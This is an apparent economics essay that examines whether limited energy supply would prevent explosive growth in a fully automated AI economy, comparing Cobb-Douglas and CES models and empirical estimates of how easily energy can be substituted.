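Technical progress also speeds up if machines do the research and a larger economy can pay for more of it. As derived earlier, growth is then hyperbolic if λ/φ (the payoff from research) and β (the returns to scale on accumulable inputs) add up to more than 1. If doubling all inputs, including energy, doubles output, then β = 1 − μ. The condition becomes

μ < λ/φ

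With λ/φ estimated at about 0.32, growth can be hyperbolic as long as μ stays below 0.32, a limit several times larger than an energy share of 5% or 10%. The newer estimate of 0.6 would raise the limit to 0.6.

But the limit applies to the combined exponent of all inputs that investment can't increase. If the exponents are 0.10 for energy, 0.05 for land and 0.20 for work that only people can do, the total is 0.35, which exceeds the limit. Energy could therefore push the total over the limit even if it isn't a severe constraint by itself.

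Exceeding the limit doesn't mean that growth is slow, either. If energy supply grows at g_E for reasons outside the model, the same steps as before give

g = μ g_E / (μ − λ/φ)

With μ = 0.40 and energy growing by 3% a year, the economy grows by 15% a year in the long run, because research still multiplies the effect of the extra energy. If the energy supply is fixed, growth gradually falls to zero.

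Critics doubt that returns to accumulable inputs are as high as these models need. Models of the form Y = A K have an exponent on capital of exactly 1, and critics point out that even a slightly lower exponent eventually brings growth to a halt. The table shows, however, that this may happen only after a hundredfold expansion or much more. A more serious objection is that the payoff from research, which is 0.32 in past data, could fall as the remaining ideas get harder. If it fell to 0.10, energy and land together could prevent hyperbolic growth at close to their present cost shares. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the payoff might fall over time.

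They also accept that measured returns to scale come from economies that weren't short of energy or land, and may not hold in one that is. They estimate the risk of a new bottleneck from history. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the beginning of agriculture, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped rising with output. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten. Their final estimate is lower, between 10% and 33%, partly because existing estimates of returns to scale are well above the 0.68 that the model requires. A single past bottleneck is very weak evidence for any such number, though, so the 40% is best read as showing only that the risk isn't negligible.

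### Scarce factors and wages

Other models with a scarce Cobb-Douglas factor lead to similar conclusions about growth and pessimistic ones about wages. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy, based on Hanson's, with equipment, labour and land, where capital can serve as equipment or as robots that replace people. In one example, the exponents are 0.3 for equipment, 0.65 for labour and 0.05 for land, and each unit of capital becomes 1% more effective every year. While robots are too expensive to use, output grows by about 0.4% a year with a constant population, and wages grow at the same rate. Once firms start using robots, output grows by 19% a year and wages fall by 1% a year.

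Wages fall because people compete with robots, and the effective number of robots grows faster than output. Landowners still receive 5% of output, and because the amount of land is fixed, rent per hectare rises by 19% a year. If energy were the fixed factor, its price would rise at the same rate.

The result depends on which machines improve. If technology improves equipment but not robots, growth rises to only 6% a year, and wages stagnate instead of falling. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation, depending on the importance of natural resources, returns to scale and the direction of technical change.

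A scarce factor has an even larger effect on wages in the model by Korinek and Suh. Without the scarce factor, full automation within 20 years leads to growth of 18% a year, and wages collapse until a person earns no more than a machine that does the same work. Wages can avoid this collapse if automation is slow enough and always leaves some tasks to people, because capital then accumulates faster than machines take over tasks.

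The scarce factor prevents this. Technology is fixed in this version of the model, so the return on extra capital falls until adding more is no longer profitable, and growth stops. But automation continues and eventually overtakes the stock of capital. In a simulation where the scarce factor has an exponent of 0.10 and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than capital, although people still have tasks that machines can't do.

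Korinek and Suh count power plants as capital, because the economy can build more of them, and solar radiation as a fixed factor. This distinction affects which value of μ to use. If 5% of output goes to energy but most of that pays for turbines, panels and the people who install them, the fixed factor's share is well below 5%. An exponent equal to energy's whole cost share is appropriate only if investment can't increase energy supply.

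### Output per unit of energy

A more basic objection to the Cobb-Douglas form is that it lets output per unit of energy rise without limit. With μ = 0.05, the function implies that an economy could cut its energy use by 50% and keep output constant with 3.7% more machines. A 90% cut would require 13% more machines, and a 99% cut would require 27% more. The last figure is implausible because many processes need a minimum amount of energy. A bakery can insulate its ovens, for example, but it can't bake the same amount of bread with 1% of the heat, whatever it spends on equipment.

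The growth formula has the same problem, since nothing in it would ever slow the rise in output per unit of energy. When output grows by 23% a year and energy supply by 3%, output per unit of energy rises by about 19% a year, or about 35-fold in 20 years and 1,200-fold in 40.

A defender can reply that a Cobb-Douglas function is only meant to apply near the conditions in which economists measured the cost share, where it is a reasonable approximation. A forecast of explosive growth only needs the function to hold for a while. Erdil and Besiroglu make a related argument about resources in general. They agree that some resource must eventually stop growth, but say this matters only if it happens soon enough to keep growth from becoming explosive.

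This reply would work if the relevant range were small, but explosive growth covers a wide range quickly. At 30% a year, output rises tenfold in under 9 years and a hundredfold in under 18. If energy supply grew by 3% a year, output per unit of energy would have to rise nearly 8-fold over the first period and about 60-fold over the second. The approximation is much safer if energy supply grows almost as fast as output. If both rose tenfold, for example, output per unit of energy would not have to rise.

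## Energy as an input that other inputs cannot replace

Unlike a Cobb-Douglas function, a CES function with an elasticity of substitution below one limits how much output an economy can get from a given amount of energy with any given technology. This makes energy a much bigger obstacle to explosive growth, even if its initial share of costs is the same 5%.

### Output when only energy is scarce

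Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, use a function of this kind to study fossil fuel in the American economy. They combine capital and labour into a bundle, and then combine the bundle with energy. If the bundle X also includes AI workers, investment can increase all of it:

Y = [(1 − μ) X^ρ + μ (qE)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

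E is the energy supply and q is energy efficiency, which rises with energy-saving technical change, so qE is effective energy. The elasticity σ now measures how easily the bundle replaces energy. If we choose units so that X, qE and Y all start at 1, μ is energy's initial cost share.

With μ = 0.05 and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05/(qE))

If effective energy stays at 1, ten times as many machines and AI workers raise output to 6.9, a hundred times as many to 16.8, and a thousand times as many to 19.6. The term 0.95/X shrinks towards zero, so output can never pass 1/0.05, which is 20.

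The same thing happens at any elasticity below one. Since ρ is negative, X^ρ tends to zero as X grows, which leaves

Y → μ^(1/ρ) qE = (1/μ)^(σ/(1−σ)) qE

The factor in front of qE is constant. Output is now proportional to effective energy, and long-run growth is the growth of energy supply plus the growth of efficiency:

g_Y = g_E + g_q

If energy supply grows by 3% a year and energy efficiency by 2%, the economy grows by about 5% a year, however fast the number of AI workers could otherwise increase. For the economy to grow by 30% a year, the two rates would have to add up to nearly 30%.

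The economy approaches this state gradually, and energy's cost share s measures how far it has come. In competitive markets it is

s = μ (Y/(qE))^((1−σ)/σ)

At an elasticity of 0.5 and with fixed effective energy, the share rises in proportion to output. It is 10% when output has doubled, 50% when output has risen tenfold, and close to 100% near the ceiling. Growth at any moment is an average of the growth rates of the two inputs, weighted by their cost shares:

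g_Y = (1 − s) g_X + s (g_E + g_q)

If the bundle grows by 30% a year and effective energy by 5%, output grows by 29% when energy's share is 5%, 17.5% when it is 50%, and 6% when it is 95%.

Trammell and Korinek describe the general rule behind this, sometimes called the Baumol condition. When inputs are strong complements, output eventually grows at the rate of the slowest-growing input, and that input's share of income tends to one. Conversely, if effective energy could grow faster than machines and AI workers, its share would fall towards zero and the economy would grow as if energy didn't matter.

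Energy's share approaches 100% only if the bundle of other inputs keeps outgrowing effective energy, which in a fully automated economy requires machines to keep improving. If they don't improve and the economy saves a constant fraction of its output, the stock of machines eventually grows no faster than output. In an economy with an elasticity of 0.5, where the stock of machines at first grows by 30% a year and effective energy by 5%, energy's share would settle at about 84%, and long-run growth would still be 5% a year.

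### How large the one-time gain is

If effective energy does not grow, unlimited amounts of every other input can multiply an economy's output by at most (1/μ)^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows this limit for an initial energy share of 5%, with the gain spread evenly over 10 or 30 years.

| Elasticity between energy and everything else | Largest possible output (start = 1) | Output when energy takes half of income | Average growth if the gain takes 10 years | Average growth if it takes 30 years |
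|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 160,000 | 10,000 | 231% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 35% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 14% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 8% | 2.5% |
| 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The ceiling on output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs. At 0.8, output could rise 160,000-fold before energy stopped growth. At 0.02, the value Hassler and colleagues use to interpret year-to-year American data, unlimited machines and AI workers would add about 6% to output. Energy's initial share of costs matters less. A smaller share leaves more room to grow, because the economy starts further from the point where energy absorbs all income. If energy started at 10% of costs instead of 5%, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 10 times initial output instead of 20.

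Like the gain from partial automation, this gain can count as explosive growth if it happens quickly enough. A 20-fold gain averages at least 30% a year if it takes no more than about 11 years. Spread evenly over 30 years, it would be fast growth but not explosive. A 2.1-fold gain is enough for two years of 30% growth but not three, and a 6% gain isn't enough for one.

These are upper limits, since no economy can have infinitely many machines, and it has to build them out of output that limited energy is already holding back. For example, an economy with an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed effective energy might save a constant fraction of its output and start out growing at 30% a year. If we ignore depreciation and improvements in machines, its growth rate halves by the time output is between six and seven times its original level, and falls to about 8% by the time output has risen tenfold. The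 tenfold rise takes almost 12 years, an average of about 22% a year, so this economy would have to start out growing faster to sustain explosive growth, even though its ceiling is 20 times its original output.

By contrast, with a Cobb-Douglas function and the same initial energy share, annual growth would still be 24% after output had risen a hundredfold.

### Energy as the essential task

Aghion and colleagues obtain the same kind of ceiling from a model with many complementary tasks. They imagine a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that makes some tasks infinitely productive but can't do the same for the others. Output is then

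Y = [sum over the remaining tasks of (productivity × input)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The infinitely productive tasks drop out of the sum, as X did above. If the economy has only two tasks, one that uses the bundle and one that uses energy, this is the formula for output proportional to qE, apart from the weight μ.

They use energy as an example, contrasting the speed of computers, which rose by a factor of about 10^11 between the Second World War and 2016, with the efficiency of power stations, which has improved only modestly. Carnot's theorem also limits power stations that run on heat. They can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of that heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 600°C and surroundings at 25°C, the limit is about 66%. If such a plant already converts 45%, even a superintelligence could improve its efficiency by less than half.

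A limit on the efficiency of a power station doesn't limit the number of power stations. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that if machines can do all the remaining tasks cheaply, the economy might still follow Y = A K, and growth could even accelerate if productivity at those tasks improved somewhat. Without any improvement, growth would be steady, but the argument doesn't rule out a steady rate of 30% a year.

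There are two versions of the energy bottleneck. If only efficiency stops improving, hyperbolic growth is impossible in the long run, but explosive growth is still possible. If the quantity of energy also grows slowly, long-run growth is slow. Carnot's theorem supports the first version, but the second requires a separate reason why people or machines can't expand energy supply quickly.

### Why automation does not remove this bottleneck

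In most of the literature, the weak links are human tasks, which automation can in principle remove. Jones expects growth to accelerate only once the vast majority of them have been automated.

A fully automated economy would still need energy. Replacing a bakery's workers with robots may well increase total energy use, because the ovens still need heat, the robots need electricity, and the former bakers still heat their homes. The economy also has to keep supplying energy, because the electricity that bakes today's loaves cannot be used again tomorrow, whereas an oven can last twenty years. Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, attributes this to the second law of thermodynamics, which makes it impossible to recycle energy completely. Lemoine concludes that adding a scarce energy input to models of robots would tend to prevent sustained growth, although robots that build solar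 panels could restore it.

The one-time gain is also smaller when the bottleneck is energy rather than labor. Suppose that 5% of tasks still need people, unlimited machines do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation then gives a 400-fold rise in output. A factor of 20 comes from removing the other bottlenecks, and this gain also occurs when energy is the bottleneck. The other factor of 20 occurs only with labor, because workers who were spread over all the tasks can move into the 5% that still need them.

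Energy has no such reserve, because idle machines can't be turned into energy the way unemployed workers can be retrained for other jobs. The economy can shift energy from less valuable uses to more valuable ones, but the elasticity already accounts for that. It can also use its surplus machines to produce more energy, which the derivation above excludes by treating E as given.

### Energy in computing and in the rest of the economy

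The elasticity σ describes the whole economy, where there are many ways of using less energy. People can insulate buildings, replace flights with video calls, or buy fewer goods made of steel and more haircuts. Inside a data centre there are far fewer. For a given generation of chips, computing power is roughly

computing power = the smaller of (chips × operations per chip) and (electricity × operations per unit of electricity)

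The elasticity of substitution between chips and electricity is near zero, so doubling the number of chips on the same power supply hardly increases the work they do. Running chips below their rated power usually saves some energy per operation, but large savings require better chips. Better software does the same work in fewer operations, so each chip can run more AI workers on the same power.

Even if the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is near zero in data centres, it could be higher in the whole economy, because firms could use smaller AI models, keep some people in their jobs or expand industries that need little computing. But flexibility elsewhere doesn't help a data centre that has chips but no power. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) therefore separates computing capacity from energy availability when it measures how much work AI can do in an economy. If two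 countries adopted AI equally widely, the one with an overloaded grid could run fewer AI workers.

Given this distinction, the calculation of the one-time gain is also flawed, because the bundle X includes AI workers, and an unlimited number of them would need unlimited electricity. Energy therefore constrains output both directly and by limiting the number of AI workers, and the two constraints reinforce each other. Suppose X combines AI workers and other capital with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, and a fixed power supply holds the number of AI workers constant. A hundredfold increase in other capital then raises X only fourfold. With an elasticity of 0.5 between X and energy, output rises about 3.5-fold. If the number of AI workers also rose a hundredfold, output would rise almost 17-fold.

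Computing can grow faster than the electricity supply for a time by taking electricity from other users. If data centres used 2% of a country's electricity, their consumption could grow by 30% a year for about 12 years before it reached half of the present supply. Individual companies have come fairly close to that pace. Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026) reports that Google's electricity consumption rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, or over 24% a year, even as the company became more efficient. Once computing uses a large part of the total, however, electricity for AI can grow only about as fast as the total supply.

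In the short run, the problem may be getting power to a particular site on time. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin says that large AI campuses grow faster than grid upgrades and government approvals. The article also says that AI's electricity use is shifting from occasional training runs to everyday operation, especially with models that spend longer working out an answer. This shift makes power supply matter more for growth models, because a shortage in operation directly reduces the number of AI workers, whereas one during training delays the next AI model.

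Whether scarce electricity would also slow AI research depends on another elasticity of substitution, between computing power and human or AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include it. If better AI and computing power for experiments are strong complements, slow growth in computing power holds back the discovery of better algorithms, however capable the AI researchers are. The same applies to the computing power that runs those researchers. If better AI can instead substitute for computing power, AI researchers could make up for missing chips by choosing their experiments more carefully, and a power shortage would slow research less.

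Even if chips and software improved so quickly that electricity for AI workers stopped being a problem, steel, cement, transport and heating would still need energy. Aghion and colleagues make a related point by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. If physical tasks are essential, even unlimited intelligence has only modest direct effects on output. It could still have large indirect effects by discovering better ways to do physical work, unless a firm physical limit caps how productive that work can become.

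### Research that saves energy

So far, we have assumed the rate at which efficiency grows. Hassler and colleagues start from the same assumption and show that, with an elasticity below one and fixed rates of progress, energy's share of income goes to 100% if energy-saving progress is too slow and to zero if it is fast enough. Only one exact combination of rates keeps the share in between.

They then let researchers choose what to improve. When energy's cost share is 5%, a 1% improvement in the bundle raises output by 0.95%, while the same improvement in energy efficiency raises it by only 0.05%. At a share of 50%, the two are equally valuable. If scarcity raises energy's share, more research therefore goes into saving energy, and the share stops rising. For American fossil fuel, they estimate a long-run share of around 7%, with consumption growing by about 1.9% a year. *Finite Resources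 and the World Economy* (2021), by the same three economists, builds a similar model of the global economy and also finds rather stable cost shares in the long run.

This is good evidence that scarce energy need not come to dominate the economy, but much weaker evidence that it would permit explosive growth. For energy's share to remain stable, effective energy must keep up with output. If output grew by 30% a year and energy supply by 10%, energy efficiency would have to rise by 18% a year, or more than fivefold in a decade. In the model's long run, with an energy share of 7%, giving up one percentage point of progress in the bundle allows about 13 more points of progress in energy efficiency. However, the estimates rest on American data from 1949 to 2009, when energy efficiency never sustained growth close to 18% a year.

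Hassler and colleagues also hold the total amount of research fixed, whereas AI could increase it. To see how much this might help, suppose that research grows in step with output, and that output is already proportional to effective energy. The earlier formula for a research-driven economy then applies, with an energy exponent of 1:

g_Y = g_E / (1 − λ/φ)

With the economy-wide estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ, output grows 4.4% a year when energy supply grows 3% a year. With the newer estimate of 0.6, output grows 7.5%. For output to grow 30% a year in the long run, energy supply would have to grow about 20% a year with the first estimate and 12% with the second.

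If λ/φ were above one for energy efficiency, growth could be hyperbolic even with a fixed energy supply. Such a ratio is conceivable for computing, since Trammell and Korinek infer ratios above one for both semiconductors and software. It is much harder to believe for baking bread or melting steel, which require heat.

### Which comes first

Energy must eventually limit growth, but it might do so before growth became explosive, soon afterwards, or only much later.

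An economy that grows by 30% a year for 20 years becomes 190 times as large. Even if every other input were unlimited, its effective energy would have to grow by at least a factor of 190 divided by the largest one-time gain.

| Elasticity | Minimum effective energy after 20 years (start = 1) | Growth in energy supply needed if efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 8% a year |
| 0.2 | 90 | 21% a year |
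| 0.02 | 179 | 25% a year |

The case for energy limiting growth early is that explosive growth happens over a few years, and the lower rows are closer to how economies behave over that period. Firms can't quickly redesign their factories, buildings and vehicles. Hassler and colleagues find much more flexibility in the long run, but it comes from decades of research in response to high prices, and at 30% annual growth, output grows nearly 14-fold in a single decade.

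A counterargument is that very fast growth also renews equipment quickly. If the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, after three years more than half of it is less than three years old. At 3% growth, the machines added to the stock over three years make up less than a tenth of it. Firms that build most of their factories from scratch can design them for expensive energy, so some of the flexibility that normally takes decades might arrive much sooner. Firms can do this only with designs that already exist or that AI researchers can develop in time, and they still need the minimum energy that a process requires.

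There is also a lot of energy left to collect. Erdil and Besiroglu put the room for growth in energy use at about three orders of magnitude. Without any gain in efficiency, an economy growing by 30% a year would need about 26 years to use it up. They find less room for built-up land, about two orders of magnitude, and conclude that explosive growth remains possible if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. (A hundredfold rise over 20 years is actually slightly too slow, at 26% a year. It would have to happen within about 17 years.)

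Their figure for energy, like Trammell and Korinek's, is a comparison with total sunlight, so it doesn't show how fast supply can grow. An economy could have a thousand times more energy within reach and still be short of energy every year.

The prices in the model give the optimists a better argument. With an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed effective energy, a tenfold rise in output would raise energy's share of income from 5% to 50%. Spending on energy would rise 100-fold, and so would its price if efficiency hadn't changed. With an elasticity of 0.2, output would only have to double for the price to rise 32-fold. At such prices, energy sources that are far too expensive today would be profitable, and an economy with abundant machines and AI workers would have a strong incentive to use them to expand energy supply. Supply seems unlikely to stay fixed for long, although some steps in construction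 can't be sped up at any price and permission to build could still be refused.

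## Evidence on how far energy use can be reduced or replaced

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs range from almost zero to about one. At the low end, energy would stop explosive growth almost at once unless effective energy grew nearly as fast as output. At the high end, it would hardly slow growth for decades. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different lengths of time. A bakery can do little within a year about the energy its ovens need, but within thirty years it can replace them with designs that nobody has invented yet.

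### American fossil fuel since 1949

The best evidence for a low elasticity comes from Hassler and colleagues, who use American data on output, capital, labour, and the price and quantity of coal, oil and gas. Energy efficiency isn't in the data, so they infer it. Rearranging the earlier formula for energy's cost share s gives

q = (Y/E) × (μ/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

The constant μ only sets the scale. Output Y, energy use E and the cost share are in the data, so each assumed value of the elasticity σ implies a history of energy efficiency q.

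Suppose an oil shock doubles energy's cost share within a year, while output and energy use barely change. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.8, energy efficiency must have fallen by 94%. If σ is 0.5, it must have fallen by 50%, and if σ is 0.02, by only 1.4%. Firms don't lose half of what they know about saving energy when oil gets expensive and regain it when oil gets cheap. Since fossil fuel's share of American output followed its price very closely, only an elasticity near zero implies a believable history of energy efficiency.

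Hassler and colleagues also estimate the elasticity formally, in a model where researchers choose what to improve. They get 0.05 with one statistical method and 0.005 with another. In the version they published in 2021, they also find very little short-run substitution.

With σ set to 0.02, estimated energy efficiency rose by only 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973. After the first oil shock, it rose by 2.5% a year until 2009. Growth in the productivity of capital and labour slowed when energy efficiency began to rise faster, then sped up again in the mid-1980s. Hassler and colleagues see this as a sign that researchers switched to finding ways to save energy when it became expensive.

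The jump could also reflect the economy's shift from manufacturing to services, which may need less energy. But Hassler and colleagues find a similar, though less pronounced, jump within manufacturing. They leave out nuclear and hydroelectric power, so some of the measured saving could be nuclear plants replacing coal and oil. This probably doesn't explain most of the jump, but it is a reason not to take the 2.5% too literally.

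The size of the trade-off between energy-saving progress and other progress is much less certain than the low elasticity. The main estimate of this trade-off implies a long-run energy share of around 7%, while an estimate based on slower movements in the data implies around 14%.

### Why energy's cost share is stable in the long run

If energy and other inputs were always such strong complements, a lasting rise in the price of energy should cause a lasting rise in its share of costs. In the American data, that share swings widely but has no obvious long-run trend.

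One explanation is that a machine's energy needs can be changed only before it is built. Economists call this a putty-clay model, because the design is soft like putty at first and hard like baked clay once the machine exists. Suppose a bakery chain replaces a twentieth of its ovens every year, and high energy prices lead it to start buying ovens that use 30% less energy. Its energy use per loaf falls by 1.5% in the first year and takes 20 years to fall by the full 30%.

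Energy use hardly responds to price from year to year but differs a lot between countries with different prices. Kehoe and Atkeson (1997), in *Models of Energy Use*, show that two different models can reproduce both patterns. In one, capital and energy remain strong complements even in the long run, and a tax that doubles the price of energy eventually lowers output by 33%. In the putty-clay model, the same tax lowers output by only 5.3%. We can therefore learn very little from short-run responses about how much scarce energy would lower output in the long run. The 33% figure is hard to believe, though, because it implies that countries where energy has long been expensive should be much poorer than the others.

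The other explanation is directed research, which, as described earlier, shifts towards saving energy when energy's cost share rises. Suppose that giving up 1% of the productivity of capital and labour always buys b% more energy efficiency. The switch raises output by b × s percent and lowers it by 1 − s percent, so it pays whenever energy's cost share s is above

1 / (1 + b)

The share settles at this level, which is 6.8% if b is 13.7, the main estimate of Hassler and colleagues.

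They also show that if b is constant and firms choose their technology one period ahead, the economy behaves as if it had a Cobb-Douglas production function. The long-run elasticity is therefore one, even if firms cannot replace any energy once the technology is in place. This supports the Cobb-Douglas models described earlier, but only over periods long enough for researchers to develop the new technology and firms to install it.

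In the long run of their model, energy efficiency rises by 3.5% a year and fossil fuel use falls by 1.5%, so output can grow by 1.9%. If the economy ran on a constant flow of energy, such as sunlight, efficiency gains wouldn't have to make up for a shrinking supply, so more research could go into everything else and energy's share would be lower.

### How slowly an economy adjusts

*Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* (Casey, 2018) builds on this work with American data from 1971 to 2014. Spending on energy averaged 8.5% of output, and output per unit of energy rose by 2.0% a year. Almost all of the improvement came from machines, vehicles and buildings that needed less energy to run. The energy sector became about 15% less efficient at turning primary energy, such as coal, into usable forms, such as electricity, because the mix of sources changed.

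In Casey's model, old technology needs energy in fixed proportion to other inputs, and research raises the long-run elasticity of substitution to one. These values are assumptions that fit the American data rather than new estimates. Casey compares this model with a Cobb-Douglas model that has the same long-run elasticity, and calculates the energy taxes that would cut energy use by 40% between 2005 and 2055 in the Cobb-Douglas model. In Casey's model, which includes directed research, the same taxes miss the target by 15 percentage points and cost consumers twice as much. Cumulative energy use over the next century is 24% higher.

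So even half a century isn't quite long enough to treat the two models as equivalent. After a decade of explosive growth, most of this adjustment would not yet have happened.

Casey shows in the published version that an unexpected gain in energy efficiency reduces the incentive for further research on saving energy, and long-run energy use ends up higher than it would have been without the gain. If AI discovered a much better motor or furnace, increased energy use might therefore offset part of the efficiency gain. Subsidies for research on saving energy do lower energy use permanently, because they change the incentive itself.

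### Sweden and the meta-analysis

Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, fit a CES function to Swedish data from 1853 to 1998. They find an elasticity between 0.64 and 0.69, far higher than the American one. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because their model implies that workers became less productive between 1850 and 1900, which makes little sense. The result disappears if they impose a lower elasticity.

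Sweden is a useful case because its records go back to a time when energy was scarce. The value of all energy, including firewood, fodder and food for workers, fell from about 90% of GDP in 1800 to just above 10% in 2000. A CES function with an elasticity below one can produce such a fall if effective energy grows faster than effective labor (the number of workers times their productivity), but a Cobb-Douglas function can't, because it holds cost shares constant. Part of the fall may have a different cause, since much of the Swedish economy in 1800 was subsistence farming and housework, which used a lot of energy.

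Stern and Kander then simulate Swedish history with some of the changes removed. If energy use had stayed at its 1800 level, income per person in 2000 would have been 42% of its actual level. Without energy-saving technical change, it would have been 24%. If the quantity, quality and efficiency of energy had not changed, income would have fallen to a third of its 1800 level. These simulations exaggerate the effect, because people would have saved and invented differently. *Economic Growth and the Transition from Traditional to Modern Energy in Sweden*, which covers 1850 to 1950, attributes more than a third of growth to energy and energy-saving progress.

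Many other studies estimate only how easily machines replace energy. *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand* (Koetse, de Groot and Florax, 2006) combines 156 estimates from 21 studies of developed countries. Each estimate is the percentage by which the ratio of capital to energy rises when energy becomes 1% more expensive, and the estimates range from about 0 to 4. The meta-analysis gives 0.26 for studies that follow an economy over time, about 0.5 for studies that follow several countries or industries over time, and about 0.8 for studies that compare several countries or industries at a single date.

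Economists usually read the last figure as the long-run elasticity, because countries have had decades to adjust to their own energy prices. It is probably too high for the world as a whole, because a country with expensive electricity can close its aluminium smelters and import aluminium, but the world can't.

The ratio of capital to energy can rise without firms using more capital. Expensive energy encourages firms to buy better equipment, but it also raises costs, so they produce less and need fewer machines. In the 2006 version of the meta-analysis, the two effects roughly cancel out except in the long run. In the version that Koetse and colleagues published in 2008, firms use more capital in every region and period. The effect on capital matters because explosive growth relies on investment staying high while energy gets more expensive.

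The table compares the estimates. Its last column applies each one to an economy where energy starts at 5% of costs and effective energy stays fixed while every other input becomes unlimited.

| Study | Data | Elasticity | Largest possible output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassler and colleagues | US fossil fuel, 1949–2009 | 0.005 to 0.05 within a year | 1.02 to 1.2 |
| Stern and Kander | Sweden, 1853–1998 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 200 to 800 |
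| Koetse and colleagues | 21 studies of developed countries | 0.26 to 0.8, capital only | Not comparable |
| Casey | US, 1971–2014 | 0 with given technology, 1 in the long run (assumed) | 1 at first, no limit in the long run |

None of these estimates covers periods of five to ten years, which matter most for explosive growth. Hassler and colleagues mention that some climate-economy models use elasticities of 0.4 to 0.5 over such periods. These values would cap output at 7 to 20 times its starting level, but they are modelling choices that nobody has tested on an economy that grows tenfold in a decade.

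### Does energy contribute more than its cost share?

A few researchers reject the link between an input's cost share and its effect on output. The best known are the physicist Reiner Kümmel and the resource economists Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr. They argue that 1% more energy raises output by several times the 0.05% that a 5% cost share would suggest. Stern and Kander summarize this tradition as holding that energy accounts for most of what looks like productivity growth, or that inventions work by letting people use more energy.

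Kümmel uses a production function called LINEX:

Y = Y₀ E exp[a(2 − (L + E)/K) + ac(L/E − 1)]

Labour, capital and energy all equal 1 in the base year. Kümmel chooses the constants a and c to fit the history of output, without using cost shares. The effect of 1% more energy is then

1 − aE/K − acL/E percent

With a = 0.2 and c = 1.5, for example, 1% more energy raises output by 0.5% in the base year, while 1% more capital raises it by 0.4% and 1% more labour by 0.1%. Kümmel's estimates of these output elasticities for whole economies are typically between a third and a half for energy, and those for labour are far below the wage share.

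Ayres and Warr's production function uses useful work as an input instead of energy. Useful work is the part of energy that ends up as motion, heat or light where people want it. The function reproduces most American economic growth from 1900 to the 1970s while assuming hardly any separate technical progress.

The standard objection is that firms would be passing up a large profit. If 1% more energy costs a firm 0.05% of its output and yields 0.4% more output, the firm should keep buying energy until the extra output is worth no more than the energy costs. Kümmel replies that firms can't do this because their machines already run at capacity and technology limits how much they can automate. This is reasonable for a year or two but less convincing over several decades, when firms can buy more machines.

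A good statistical fit also can't show what caused the growth, because output, capital and energy use have mostly risen together. Growth itself raises energy use, since richer people use more energy. And useful work rises whenever engines and furnaces get more efficient, so Ayres and Warr's energy input includes some of the technical progress that their model is meant to do without.

Even if the standard theory is right, a sudden energy shortage can reduce output far more than energy's cost share suggests. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.02 and a cost share of 5%, cutting energy by 10% lowers output by about 4.5%. A Cobb-Douglas function would need an energy exponent of about 0.44 to produce the same loss, which is close to Kümmel's estimates. The cost share accurately predicts the effect of the first small reduction, but the price of energy then rises sharply. Low substitutability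 can therefore explain why energy seems so important in a crisis, and Swedish history suggests it can also explain energy's importance in economies where energy is always scarce. Stern and Kander find that by the second half of the 20th century, technical progress that made labour more productive had become the main source of Swedish growth.

If Kümmel is right, however, the Cobb-Douglas results change a lot. An energy exponent of 0.4 is above the limit of 0.32 for hyperbolic growth, though below the limit of 0.6 that follows from the newer estimate of research productivity. With technical progress of 1% a year and energy growth of 3%, a fully automated economy would grow by 5.5% a year in the long run if the exponent were 0.4, compared with 23% if it were 0.05.

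### Current trends

In recent years the United States has mostly spent between 5% and 7% of GDP on energy, less than Casey's average for 1971 to 2014. These shares depend on what is counted. The fossil fuel share that Hassler and colleagues use was only about 3% in 1949, because it is based on the value of fuel before the fuel is turned into electricity or delivered.

World output per unit of energy has risen steadily for 40 years, according to *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2025). The energy used per unit of output has therefore fallen, recently by roughly 1% to 2% a year.

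AI chips have improved much faster. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs about 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and draws 400 watts. The B200, from 2024, performs about 2,250 trillion and draws 1,000 watts. Operations per joule rose from 0.78 trillion to 2.25 trillion, about 30% a year. Using fewer bits per number raises the gain further. These figures exclude the energy used for cooling and networking.

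When energy is a strong complement to other inputs, long-run growth equals the combined growth of energy supply and energy efficiency. The next table applies this to the trends.

| Trend in efficiency | Gain per year | Growth if energy supply rises 3% a year | Energy supply growth needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fossil fuel, 1949–1973 | 0.1% | 3% | 30% |
| World economy, recent | 1.5% | 5% | 28% |
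| US fossil fuel, 1973–2009 | 2.5% | 6% | 27% |
| AI chips (growth of computation, not output) | 30% | 34% | 0% |

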